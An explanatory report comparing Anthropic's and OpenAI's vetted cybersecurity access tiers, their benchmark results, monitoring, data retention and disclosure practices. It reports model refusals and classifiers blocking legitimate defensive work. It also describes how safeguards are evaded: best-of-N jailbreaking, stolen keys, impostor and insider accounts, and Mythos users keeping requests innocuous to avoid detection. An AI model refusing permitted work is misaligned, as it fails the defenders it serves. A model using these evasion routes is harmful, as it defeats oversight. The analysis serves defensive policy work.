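A bank could need all three of Anthropic's tiers. If its analysts find an unfamiliar program on an employee's laptop, Defense Access lets them use Claude to take the program apart and work out how it got in. The bank's red team needs Red Team Access to try the same way into the bank's own network. A test of the system that moves money between banks belongs in Specialized Access, because a mistake there could affect other institutions and their customers. At OpenAI, the analysts would use Blue and the red team Red.

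Anthropic advises customers to keep each tier in its own workspace, role or cloud account. It suggests giving Defense Access to most of the security team and to developers who do some security work, and Specialized Access only to the small group whose work the Red Team safeguards still block. Everyone else would have no special access.

The boundary between Defense Access and Red Team Access is hard to draw because the most convincing way to check whether a vulnerability is real is often to build a working exploit. Defense Access covers the check, but exploit development belongs to Red Team Access. OpenAI avoids part of this difficulty by placing exploit validation in Red. As a result, individual maintainers can use Blue to find a flaw but may then be unable to prove that it is serious.

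Some of Anthropic's universal bans are hard to enforce. The ban on requests with a stated malicious purpose catches only people who state it. The ban on extortion is hard to apply because extortion depends partly on what someone does with stolen data after the model has helped obtain it. The ban on destroying data is easier to enforce because the commands themselves can reveal the purpose.

Approval for security work doesn't lift Anthropic's other safeguards, such as those on biological research. It also doesn't guarantee much use of the strongest models. Pro members can use Mythos only by buying usage credits. Max and Ultra members can spend up to half of their weekly allowance on Mythos and Claude Fable models combined, and then have to buy credits or switch to another model.

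OpenAI's line-up may soon change. The company published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report on the next models in the series, twelve days after launching GPT-6 Cyber.

### Anthropic's test of its tiers

Anthropic measured the effect of its tiers by running Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, a set of ten challenges that each require a model to plan and carry out a multi-stage hacking operation. The model attempted each challenge five times under each set of safeguards. Help Net Security reported the results in October.

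| Access | Trials that met a block | Trials that succeeded | Trials that failed without a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50, all at the first prompt | 0 | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 | 4 | 0 |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 | 16 |

Most of the blocks under Defense Access are intended, because CyScenarioBench measures offensive skill and Defense Access doesn't permit offensive operations. In the four successes, the model therefore completed work that the tier is supposed to exclude.

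A leak rate of 4 in 50, or 8%, would matter more if an attacker could keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance, ten attempts would give a 57% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.92^10). The attacker's real odds are probably worse. All four successes may have come from one or two challenges where the safeguards are weak, in which case repeated attempts at the others would achieve little. Each failed attempt also gives Anthropic another chance to notice the account.

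The safeguards never intervened under Red Team Access, so the 16 failures were due to the model's lack of skill. On these tasks, a criminal who had taken over an approved red team's account would have got as much help from the model as the red team did. Protection at this tier therefore depends on vetting, which should keep such people out, and on monitoring, which should catch those who get in. The remaining blocks on ransomware and high-risk safety systems may still matter, but nothing in the ten challenges triggered them. The benchmark would also be of little use for comparing Red Team Access with Specialized Access, because Red Team Access had already removed every block the benchmark could detect.

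Fifty trials over ten challenges are a small sample, and Anthropic was testing its own safeguards. Members also get Mythos models, so the success rate for Opus 5.5 may not match what an intruder could achieve with the account's best model. But CyScenarioBench is also used outside Anthropic. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security lab Irregular, includes it as one of three sets of offensive tests.

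### OpenAI's completion rates

OpenAI tested how often its models respond to advanced security requests, including requests to bypass a login, gain higher privileges on a machine or chain several exploits. It calls the result the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, normal safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
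| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the system-level safeguards from GPT-5.6 Sol raised the share of requests it answered by only half a percentage point, because its trained refusals still blocked 98% of them. OpenAI had to change the model itself to make most of these answers available. An earlier attempt, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was only partly successful. It still declined more than 40% of requests, although all its users were approved for offensive work.

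Blue may give its members more offensive help than the 2.0% suggests. OpenAI designed the evaluation behind that figure to show how far GPT-5.6-Cyber had reduced refusals, so it chose requests that the ordinary model tends to refuse. On ExploitBench, which tests exploit writing, GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber under the standard limit of 300 turns, though the gap narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600. Sol's refusals evidently don't cover all exploit writing, at least in a controlled test, so a Blue member may get offensive help if the request looks like ordinary research.

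These results also indicate that GPT-5.6-Cyber's main advantage is that it refuses fewer requests. It beat Sol on ExploitGym and on a test of finding new vulnerabilities and judging their severity. But it did worse on another test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to its reports sometimes being shorter and less detailed. A red team that mainly needs a model to read code and describe the problems clearly might do just as well with Blue.

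The completion rates can't be compared directly with Anthropic's results because OpenAI counted whether a model responded to a request, while Anthropic counted whether a model completed a whole operation. A model could answer 95% of requests and still fail most operations, because its answers were wrong or because one bad step ruined the rest. The companies also used different models and tasks, and each chose its own test, so the gap between 2.0% under Blue and 8% under Defense Access doesn't mean that Anthropic's lower tier is four times as permissive.

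### GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Cyber, its Critical-rated version of Astra, to a small group of Daybreak Red customers. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as a model that finds and validates exploitable flaws while staying within the scope researchers set.

GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, about one and a half times its predecessor's score. Comparing it with Astra, the model available to Blue members, is more useful for understanding the tiers. On a test of attacks on websites, GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3% of the flaws present, and Astra found 32%. On RemoteExploitBench, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, while Astra with Blue access refused all of them, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). GPT-6 Cyber failed only one task, so there were probably about 20.

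Astra's zero on RemoteExploitBench came entirely from refusals, so it doesn't show what Astra could do if it tried. The difference in recall on the website test, however, could reflect greater skill. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Cyber is better than Astra on most security tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse, according to The Vanguard USA, which cites the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop. Riley writes that Irregular found a smaller gap, judging the two models broadly comparable except on long tasks with many steps, where GPT-6 Cyber did better.

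Irregular's judgment deserves more weight than OpenAI's because Irregular isn't selling the model, although it did work with OpenAI to evaluate Astra. Astra was already a large advance on the previous generation, solving 86 of the 226 challenges in Irregular's FrontierCyber suite, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If GPT-6 Cyber is only somewhat better, much of what a Red customer gains over a Blue member is again a model that refuses less.

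Neither Astra nor GPT-6 Cyber got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own set of challenges, which seems at odds with the Critical rating, since that rating concerns attacks on hardened systems. But the rating doesn't depend only on those challenges, because Astra defeated a hardened browser and a hardened operating system in OpenAI's expert-led trials. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* notes little independent verification of the benchmark results.

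At launch, OpenAI planned to extend GPT-6 Cyber to all approved Red customers over the following weeks. Customers use it through Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, or through the API, which lets their own software send requests to the model. By default, API requests must come from approved networks, so a stolen key should be of little use elsewhere. OpenAI also created a separate Red group for organisations that defend critical infrastructure.

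OpenAI added more safeguards to the new model, even though the tier exists to remove them. It limits requests that could severely harm critical infrastructure and checks whether the user is authorized to do what the model is doing. High-risk requests trigger more frequent checks with OpenAI. OpenAI said it refined the safeguards after a trial by Dragos, a company that protects industrial control systems. In a mock power plant, GPT-6 Cyber found two previously unknown flaws in software for managing protective relays, the devices that cut the current when something goes wrong. The flaws could expose the settings that determine when a circuit breaker trips.

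With GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's upper tier became more like Anthropic's Red Team Access. Both companies let approved organisations develop exploits but restrict some work that could cause widespread physical harm. Anthropic has a further tier for organisations that need to test systems where such harm is possible, with the US government involved in the review. OpenAI relies on limits within Red and on its new group for infrastructure defenders.

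### When safeguards block permitted work

OpenAI acknowledges that its system-level safeguards "can also block legitimate defensive work". Even occasional mistakes can be a serious problem for an AI agent, which may need dozens of steps to finish a task and can fail if any one of them is blocked. If a classifier wrongly blocks 2% of harmless steps, and the steps are independent, the agent has only a 36% chance of getting through 50 of them (0.98^50). The risk of being blocked also compounds for an attacker whose operation has many steps, so a more lenient classifier helps both attackers and defenders.

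Some security workers say the lower tiers are still too strict. Max Justicz, who found the Ubuntu flaw with Daybreak Blue, told Fernholz of TechCrunch that OpenAI appeared to have "nerfed" Blue since then, making it worse at finding vulnerabilities. This is one user's impression, and he offered no measurements. But the researchers' complaint about attackers with open-weight models is plausible, because restricting Blue affects people who have shown OpenAI their identity documents but not attackers who use other models.

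According to Infobae's *OpenAI entrenará sus IA con chats de expertos en ciberseguridad* (2026), OpenAI emailed individual members that they would lose Blue access through the API from 20 November. Their API keys would keep working, but the usual refusals of security requests would return. They could still use Blue in Codex by logging in with their ChatGPT accounts. To keep Blue access through the API, they would have to move to a business account. A researcher whose tool sends hundreds of programs to the model for inspection would have to rebuild it around Codex or move to a business account.

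In the same email, OpenAI announced that it would train its models on individuals' Blue sessions from 29 November, even if they had opted out of training elsewhere. It said this was partly to strengthen its protections against misuse. Researchers objected because a session can contain a client's code or an unfixed flaw. Infobae reports that OpenAI then promised a specific way to opt out, and The Vanguard USA cites a later CyberScoop report that customers could continue to opt out.

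OpenAI has mainly responded to complaints about refusals by training models that refuse less and offering them in Red. It presented GPT-5.6-Cyber's 95.0% completion rate as a response to researchers who had met persistent refusals from GPT-5.5-Cyber. SpecterOps, a security firm with early access, said the new model took less than a day to finish work that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of intermittent effort. In the testimonial, which OpenAI chose for its announcement, SpecterOps credited better reasoning as well as fewer refusals. OpenAI also offers individual researchers wider access to Astra through Blue, and says it aims to "dramatically expand Daybreak", including for independent researchers and open-source maintainers.

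Anthropic says it is still refining its safeguards to reduce mistaken blocks in every tier. It tells blocked members to check first that an administrator has given them access, and then that their work falls within their tier. On most of its products, approval has no effect until an administrator gives the member access. If a member passes both checks and is still blocked, the block may be a mistake.

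Neither company's published test measures how often safeguards interrupt legitimate defensive work. CyScenarioBench and OpenAI's completion rate are both based on offensive tasks, most of which the lower tiers are meant to block. To find out, a company would need to run a large set of ordinary defensive jobs, such as malware analysis and patch checking, under Defense Access or Blue and count how many are interrupted. Without that count, outsiders can't tell whether the complaints come from a few users or from most of the people these tiers are meant to help.

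## How well do monitoring and account security catch abuse?

In Anthropic's own test, its safeguards blocked nothing under Red Team Access, so protection at that level depends on monitoring members' activity over time and on account security rules. These rules work well against a stolen password but less well against a dishonest employee. Nobody outside the companies knows how much abuse the monitoring misses.

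### Monitoring after approval

Anthropic keeps the prompts and answers of its most capable models for 30 days. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains the policy, which took effect on 9 June 2026. The policy covers the Mythos models and the Fable models, which are the Mythos models with extra safeguards on hacking and biology. Members of the Cyber Verification Program must accept retention for every model in the program unless they have an exemption.

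Automated systems search the stored records for signs of misuse. By default, nobody at Anthropic can read a conversation. If the systems flag one, a reviewer from a small approved group can open it. Each time a reviewer does so, the system adds an entry to a log that reviewers can't alter. Anthropic deletes the conversation after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

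If Anthropic sees activity that violates its policies, it can review, narrow or withdraw a member's access at its sole discretion. Narrowing is useful when the evidence is unclear. For example, a company that lost Red Team Access but kept Defense Access could still investigate a break-in while Anthropic looked into the flagged activity.

This kind of monitoring usually catches abuse after it has happened. By the time a reviewer opens a flagged conversation, the model may already have supplied the exploit. The reviewer can stop the next request, and the record may help investigators or make it possible to warn a victim, but the user keeps whatever the model has produced.

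OpenAI has published less about how it reviews Daybreak accounts. In August it listed monitoring among its controls and said it would improve that monitoring in the coming weeks. It also urged Codex customers to turn on auto-review, which checks an agent's riskier actions before the agent carries them out and can block destructive ones. But OpenAI did not require customers to use auto-review, and someone who intends to do damage has no reason to use it.

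### Why zero data retention gets in the way

Many companies that handle sensitive information ask AI developers for zero data retention, meaning the developer keeps no record of their prompts and outputs. Anthropic's *Zero data retention*, a page about its programming tool Claude Code, says the company processes each session in real time and stores nothing after the model answers. Anthropic makes exceptions when it needs the data to comply with the law or combat misuse.

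A classifier can still check each request under this arrangement, but it can't compare the request with earlier ones, which is the only way to detect some attacks. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt in the hope that one will get past the safeguards. A single version may look like an odd question, so a classifier that checks each one separately can miss an attack that would be obvious from the whole series.

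Stolen credentials cause the same difficulty. Suppose a bank's developers have used Claude for months to review its code during office hours. One night, someone using the account starts asking about other companies' login systems. Each question could come from a legitimate tester, and only someone who knows the account's history would find the change suspicious. Anthropic has seen misuse through stolen enterprise credentials, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) notes that requests made with a stolen key look ordinary when viewed individually.

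Anthropic therefore ended zero data retention for its strongest models in June. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the company acknowledged the policy could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't follow. Customers objected. Many firms in regulated industries accepted the security argument but still couldn't use the models, because letting another company hold their data meant notifying their own customers, changing contracts and satisfying internal rules on sensitive material.

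The case for some retention is strong, but Anthropic hasn't explained why the period should be 30 days. It says only that detection requires storing data "for a meaningful period of time". A longer period would help detect slow operations but also leave more confidential material to steal or misuse.

In September Anthropic partly relented, offering eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until it had a replacement ready. An organisation with this exemption can also use every model in the Cyber Verification Program with zero retention for its internal work. Some of the members with the fewest blocks may therefore also be the ones Anthropic monitors least. Large regulated companies are unlikely to be fronts for criminals, but thieves can steal their credentials and employees can misuse their access.

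Metz reports that OpenAI still offers zero retention to eligible customers of its most advanced models. It is also testing private inference, which would hide prompts and answers from OpenAI even while its computers process them. That would protect customers' secrets better than a promise to delete their data, but OpenAI's staff could not investigate a suspicious conversation unless the customer chose to share it.

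### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic's replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, keeps the records but lets the customer hold them. The company announced it on 1 September and released a public beta on 23 November. It was not yet generally available at the start of December, and support for Microsoft's Foundry platform was still to come.

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* looks at Anthropic's new system alongside OpenAI's Private Safety Processing. It suggests that anyone sending private data to an AI service ask where the provider stores the data, how long it keeps it and what it does with it. Anthropic's system stores records for 30 days in the customer's own cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys, and Anthropic's software checks them.

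1. The software, which the cloud provider runs, scans the stored conversations for patterns across many requests, such as an attempt to develop hacking tools or signs of a stolen credential.
2. If it finds a possible threat, it creates what Anthropic calls Safety Case. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reports that this contains neither prompts nor responses, and that customers can feed it into the systems they already use for security alerts.
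3. The customer's security team looks up the conversations and decides what to do.
4. Anthropic receives an alert too, but can't see the related data.

In Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, storage in the customer's account, customer-held keys and fully automated review are separate options, so a customer can adopt only some of them. Anthropic doesn't charge for them, but the customer pays the cloud provider for storage.

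The new system is a clear improvement for a company that would otherwise have zero retention, because it can connect requests made on different days. It is also well suited to detecting a stolen account, because the company wants to catch the thief and its staff know better than Anthropic whether an employee was working that night and which systems the team had permission to test.

Monitoring works less well when the customer is the one committing the abuse. If the owner of an approved testing firm is using Claude to rob people, the detailed alert goes to the owner. Anthropic gets its own alert that something may be wrong, but its reviewers can't open the conversation to find out. They would have to question the customer or restrict its access based on little evidence. The Cyber Verification Program requires human review of automated flags by default, so Anthropic is giving up a check it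 otherwise treats as necessary.

Separate storage may also make it harder to detect an operation spread across several customers' accounts. Anthropic justified retention partly by saying that sophisticated misuse can involve many accounts, but it hasn't explained how it will compare conversations that different customers hold under different keys. It also can't use the customers' data to train its classifiers, so an attack on one company won't directly improve detection for the others.

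It is also unclear how much activity each scan covers. In September Anthropic said that the software would examine a "rolling window" of traffic but did not give its length. Metz's article mentions "occasional 15-minute scans", which could mean scans that last 15 minutes or that cover 15 minutes of activity. If each scan covered only 15 minutes of activity, the software would need another way to keep information from earlier sessions, or it would miss many of the slow attacks that were the reason for keeping data.

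Anthropic worked on the system with more than 100 customers, including a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every American bank that regulators class as systemically important worldwide. These companies can assign staff to review alerts, but a small water utility may have nobody to do it. Review by Anthropic's employees is probably safer for such a customer than control over its own logs.

### Four kinds of account abuse

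Someone can misuse a vetted account by obtaining it under a false identity, stealing it, working for its owner, or buying its output through a product. Each route requires different countermeasures.

| Abuse | Main countermeasures | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| False identity | Identity and business checks, monitoring of what the account does | A convincing impostor can also obey every account rule |
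| Stolen account | Hardware keys, short-lived credentials, managed devices | An intruder can act through an employee's logged-in computer |
| Insider at an approved firm | Background checks, seat limits, managed devices, advance approval of tests | The employee has a valid account and a plausible reason to use it |
| Resale through an approved product | Separate approval for each product, staff between customer and model | The firm may accept a customer's false claim to own the target |

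TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reports that Anthropic named security research programs, educational accounts and start-up schemes as the three routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. Anthropic has tightened its checks on all three. Those it accused mainly wanted to copy the model's abilities, but someone planning a cyberattack could use such an account too. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes a trade in accounts and fake credentials, so an impostor does not need to be good at forgery.

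An impostor can meet account security rules by buying a hardware key and changing passwords as often as required. Monitoring may catch the impostor later, if the account's activity doesn't match the work described in the application.

#### Stolen accounts

The account rules are most useful against theft. Anthropic makes them stricter at each tier.

| Anthropic tier | Security that the organisation must attest to |
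|---|---|
| Defense Access | Multi-factor authentication, and API keys replaced at least every seven days |
| Red Team Access | Phishing-resistant authentication, seven-day replacement of keys, company accounts, devices the organisation controls, limits on outbound network connections, background checks |
| Specialized Access | The Red Team requirements, plus single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices |

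Multi-factor authentication requires something besides a password, often a code from a phone. It stops a thief who has only the password, but a fake login page can collect both the password and the code and pass them to the real site within seconds. A hardware key prevents this because it checks the site's address and won't produce a valid login for a fake site. OpenAI has required hardware keys for all individual Daybreak accounts since 1 September. Anthropic will require phishing-resistant authentication for Defense Access from 15 December, as it already does for the higher tiers.

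Software that uses a model can't press a button on a hardware key, so it often identifies itself with an API key, a string of characters that works for anyone who has a copy. Developers sometimes leave these keys in public code by mistake. Replacing them every week limits how long a stolen copy works, but a key stolen at a random moment would still work for three and a half days on average. Max Justicz used Daybreak Blue to find a serious flaw in Ubuntu in two hours, so an intruder would have plenty of time to misuse a stolen key.

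From 15 December, Anthropic won't accept static or long-lived keys for Defense Access. It recommends Workload Identity Federation, in which a program proves where it is running and receives a temporary credential. On Anthropic's own developer platform, the two higher tiers already require API keys to be turned off.

None of this helps if malware is running on an employee's laptop after the employee has logged in, because the requests then come from the right person's session on the right machine. Anthropic requires Red Team members to use devices their organisation controls, which lets the employer install protection and inspect the machine. It explicitly requires malware protection only for Specialized Access. That seems late, because Red Team Access already includes exploit development.

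Anthropic can enforce some of these rules itself. Its platform shows administrators which settings don't meet the requirements, and a workspace stays inactive until they fix them. Seat limits work in a similar way. But Anthropic can't enforce a background check through a setting. According to its help page, organisations only have to attest to the listed controls, though Help Net Security reported in October that applicants had to provide proof. If the help page describes the whole procedure, an organisation can get access by attesting to controls it doesn't have.

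#### Insiders and resale

A dishonest employee can misuse the model with their own login. Background checks may reveal a past conviction, but not a grudge that develops after the check. Seat limits reduce the number of people the employer has to trust, and limits on outbound connections may keep an employee's tools from reaching a target outside the authorised test.

If an employer approves tests in advance, a reviewer can compare the approvals with the records. For example, the reviewer could see that the team had permission to attack the company's payroll system on Tuesday, but an employee was attacking a supplier on Thursday. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, companies would do well to send alerts about the red team to someone outside it, so that employees' teammates aren't the ones reviewing them.

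Resale could undo the vetting, because one approved company could pass access on to thousands of customers who haven't been vetted. Anthropic guards against this by approving each service or product separately. Products for outside customers must also have data retention turned on, even if the member is allowed to use zero retention internally.

OpenAI follows much the same principle with its partners. In OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, only the approved partner has access to the model, and safeguards can include identity verification, a defined scope for testing, logging and human oversight. OpenAI tells prospective partners that customers get either a product limited to certain tasks and selected outputs, or the results of work by the partner's trained staff.

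A customer who can't prompt the model can still claim to own a competitor's server and hire an honest testing firm to attack it. The firm has to verify ownership, and a lab that sees only the firm's account may find nothing unusual about the job.

### What a flag is worth

Even an accurate monitoring system can produce mostly false alarms when few accounts are hostile. To use invented figures, suppose 100 of a program's 20,000 accounts (0.5%) are hostile, and the system flags 95% of the hostile accounts and 1% of the honest ones. It would flag 95 hostile accounts and 199 honest ones, so about two-thirds of the flagged accounts would be honest.

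- Hostile accounts flagged: 0.95 × 100 = 95
- Honest accounts flagged: 0.01 × 19,900 = 199
- Share of flags that are right: 95 / (95 + 199) = 95 / 294, or about 32%

Two out of three flagged accounts belong to honest defenders. If the company automatically suspended every flagged account, it would interrupt 199 of these defenders, some perhaps while their systems were under attack. The company needs people to review the flags and responses milder than a ban to use during the review.

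Better vetting makes this harder, because it reduces the number of hostile accounts without reducing false alarms. In the table, only the share of hostile accounts changes, and the detection rates stay the same.

| Hostile share of 20,000 accounts | Hostile accounts flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 950 | 190 | 83% |
| 0.5% | 95 | 199 | 32% |
| 0.05% | 9 or 10 | 200 | About 5% |

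The assumption that only 1% of honest accounts are flagged is probably too low for a red team, whose normal work includes writing exploits and imitating criminals. If the system flagged 10% of the honest accounts in the original example, it would produce 1,990 false alarms, and only about 5% of its flags would be correct. Monitoring at the higher tiers therefore has to rely more on other evidence, such as where the requests come from and whose systems they concern.

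A company that reviews its own alerts under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards faces a similar problem. If all its employees are honest and nobody has stolen an account, every alert is false. After a few months of false alerts, its staff may stop reviewing them carefully.

The first calculation also treats an account as something the system either catches or misses. In practice an attacker may use it many times before anyone notices. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that monitoring catches each hostile session with probability 0.2 and that the sessions are independent. The average number of sessions that go uncaught before the first catch is

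(1 − 0.2) / 0.2 = 4

The attacker also has an 11% chance of completing ten sessions without being caught (0.8^10). The average number of uncaught sessions would fall to one if the detection probability per session were 0.5, and rise to 19 if it were 0.05.

The chance of catching an attacker probably isn't independent from one session to the next. An attacker who finds an approach that monitoring overlooks will use it again, so later sessions are less likely to be caught than the first. Stored records make later sessions easier to catch, because the system can combine several weak signs that wouldn't justify a flag separately. With zero retention, earlier sessions don't help the system recognise later ones.

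The importance of four uncaught sessions depends on the attacker's goal. A long extortion campaign might need dozens of sessions, so catching the attacker after the fifth would stop most of it. But an attacker who needs only one exploit has an 80% chance of finishing a single session uncaught, and closing the account after that achieves little.

### Known cases and unknown rates

Anthropic said in September that it had seen "substantial evidence of attempted misuse" over the previous few months, from ordinary fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks. Its threat intelligence report that month described an operation against roughly 50 organisations. According to Help Net Security, an AI agent in that operation handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. This supports Anthropic's argument for monitoring activity across sessions, since a check on a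 single request could easily miss how it fitted with the others.

Cases like this show that Anthropic finds some abuse, but not what proportion it finds. A company that bans 100 accounts may have caught almost every abuser or one in 50. More bans can mean better detection or more abuse. There seem to be no independent estimates of what share of abuse either company's monitoring misses, how often it flags honest members, or how long an abuser typically keeps access.

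Outsiders could estimate the share of abuse that monitoring misses if a developer let independent testers misuse some approved accounts against practice targets, without telling the staff who review flags which accounts they were. The testers could then count how many accounts the reviewers caught and measure how long it took. They would need to imitate several kinds of abuse, because a system that quickly detects a stolen key might never detect an employee who misuses their access gradually.

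The best-known report of unauthorised use concerns Claude Mythos Preview. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. The report relied on one unnamed person and on documents Bloomberg had viewed. One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group still had access when the report appeared.

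Anthropic's spokesperson confirmed only that the company was investigating a claim of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*). Anthropic doesn't appear to have published what it found. The Decoder reported at the time that there was no indication of access beyond the contractor's environment (*Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*), although Bloomberg's source said the group could also use other unreleased models.

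The group reportedly used Mythos for harmless jobs such as building simple websites. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* attributes this to a wish to avoid Anthropic's attention. If that is right, monitoring for dangerous requests would have found nothing, and Anthropic would have had to notice that the users were unauthorized.

David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen". He estimated that thousands of people across the roughly 40 companies with access could probably use the model, and said each addition made a leak more likely. Anthropic's later limits of 75 and 25 users address this risk among its customers, but they would not have prevented this incident, because the reported route ran through Anthropic's own contractor. To close that route,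 Anthropic would have to apply similar limits, along with the device rules and background checks, to the outside companies that work for it.

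## Do defenders repair flaws before attackers use them?

Companies that find flaws in their own software have often repaired them quickly. Open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers, have not kept up. By 2 November 2026 Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to such projects and knew of patches for 629.

Vetted access is supposed to give defenders a head start, so that they can find and fix flaws while attackers still have weaker models. In June Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. In that time, someone has to find a flaw, confirm that it is real, report it, write and release a patch, and install it on every affected machine. Until the patch is installed, an attacker who finds the same flaw can still use it.

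### One flaw in Chrome

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to examine V8, Chrome's engine for web programs. The model found two previously unknown flaws that an attacker could combine. One of them is now listed as CVE-2026-15903.

The flaw was in V8's optimising compiler, which speeds up web programs partly by leaving out safety checks it treats as unnecessary. OpenAI explains that the compiler wrongly skipped a check when converting values to whole numbers, so an undefined value could turn into a very large number. If a program then used that number as a position in an array (a list of values in memory), the compiler could treat the position as inside the array and omit the check that would have caught the mistake. The program could then read or overwrite memory belonging to something else.

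An attacker could exploit this flaw by getting someone to open a web page. Chrome confines the damage with barriers called sandboxes. The other flaw that GPT-5.6-Cyber found offered a way past the sandbox around V8's memory, but an attacker would still have had to escape the browser's own sandbox to take over the computer.

OpenAI's researchers checked the findings and reported them privately to Google. This is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker first and publishes details after a fix or an agreed deadline. Google reserved a CVE number on 15 July and published the entry on 20 July, according to MITRE's official record, *CVE-2026-15903* (2026). Chrome 150.0.7871.128 contains the fix. OpenAI's account omits the date of its report to Google, so outsiders can't work out how long the repair took. It also gives a CVE number for only one of the two flaws.

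Chrome shares most of its code with Chromium, an open-source browser that other companies build on, so their products needed the fix too. Mondoo's *Chromium* (2026), an entry in a vulnerability database, lists the fix for Microsoft's Edge browser under 17 July. If that date is right, the fix was available about three days before the official record described the flaw.

Fixes were installed less evenly. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-15903* lists the status of Chromium in Debian, a widely used version of Linux. For one Debian release, the security archive had a repaired package based on Chromium 154, four major versions after the fix first appeared, but the main archive still had a vulnerable one. Computers that used only the main archive were therefore still at risk.

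The flaw has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-15903* (2026) recorded no known exploitation as of 22 July, two days after the official record appeared. As of that date, defenders seem to have repaired the flaw before attackers used it. But Google has a large security team and Chrome normally updates itself, so most other software makers would find this harder to do.

### Deadlines and hidden findings

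A researcher who reports a flaw privately has to decide how long to wait before publishing it. Publishing at once would help attackers, but without a deadline the software's maker could leave the flaw open for years. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026) gives makers 90 days, the industry standard, and allows 14 more if they are making progress. If attackers are already using a critical flaw, Anthropic aims for a fix or a workaround within seven days and may allow seven more. If a maintainer doesn't answer within 30 days, Anthropic tries to bring in an outside coordinator.

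Anthropic generally waits 45 days after a patch comes out before publishing full technical details, to give users time to install the patch. If it reported a flaw on 1 March and the maintainer released a patch on 31 March, full details would normally follow on 15 May. Without a patch, Anthropic would publish on 30 May, or on 13 June if it had granted the extension.

Ninety days is a reasonable time to fix one flaw, but a maintainer who receives 45 reports on the same day has an average of two days for each. Anthropic therefore promises to agree on a sustainable pace before sending large numbers of findings to a single project. This protects the maintainer, but unreported flaws remain open in the meantime.

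Outsiders can't inspect these findings while they are secret, so Anthropic publishes a cryptographic hash of each one it has reported or plans to report. A hash function turns a document of any length into a code of fixed length. The same document always gives the same code, a small change gives a completely different code, and nobody can feasibly work back from the code to the document. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) describes the procedure:

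1. Anthropic writes a structured record of the finding. It includes the project, the location of the faulty code, the type of flaw, the severity ratings, a description, and the steps for reproducing the flaw. It also includes a separate hash of the working demonstration.
2. Anthropic computes a hash of this record with a standard function, SHA-3-512, and adds it to a public ledger.
3. When the disclosure period ends, Anthropic publishes the record.
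4. Anyone can then compute the record's hash and compare it with the one in the ledger.

If the hashes match, Anthropic can't have changed the record since it published the hash. It couldn't, for example, wait until another researcher announced a flaw and then insert that flaw into an old entry. But a matching hash doesn't prove that the flaw is real or serious, or when Anthropic found it, because the dates in the ledger come from Anthropic's own records and may be earlier than the day the hash first appeared. A copy of the ledger that an outsider saved on a known date would be better evidence.

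Anthropic never removes hashes, so it can't quietly drop its mistakes. In November the ledger had 7,349 entries, including 419 that Anthropic had withdrawn. In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none of the flaws had been patched, that something about the data looked "fishy", and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. The hashes only partly address his complaint, because people can't use them to check the details until Anthropic reveals those details.

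### What Glasswing's partners found and fixed

Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, CNA reported in October. Anthropic found about 5,500 more by scanning open-source software between April and October. More than 33,000 of all these flaws have a high or critical rating so far.

The partners' figure comes from a survey. Only 33 organisations supplied the data, according to the Italian technology site Punto Informatico. Anthropic expects the true total to be at least five times higher, which is roughly the result of scaling up from 33 organisations to Glasswing's 200 or so members. That estimate could be too high because most members joined in June and had much less time to search by the end of July, and because organisations with a lot to report may have been more likely to answer.

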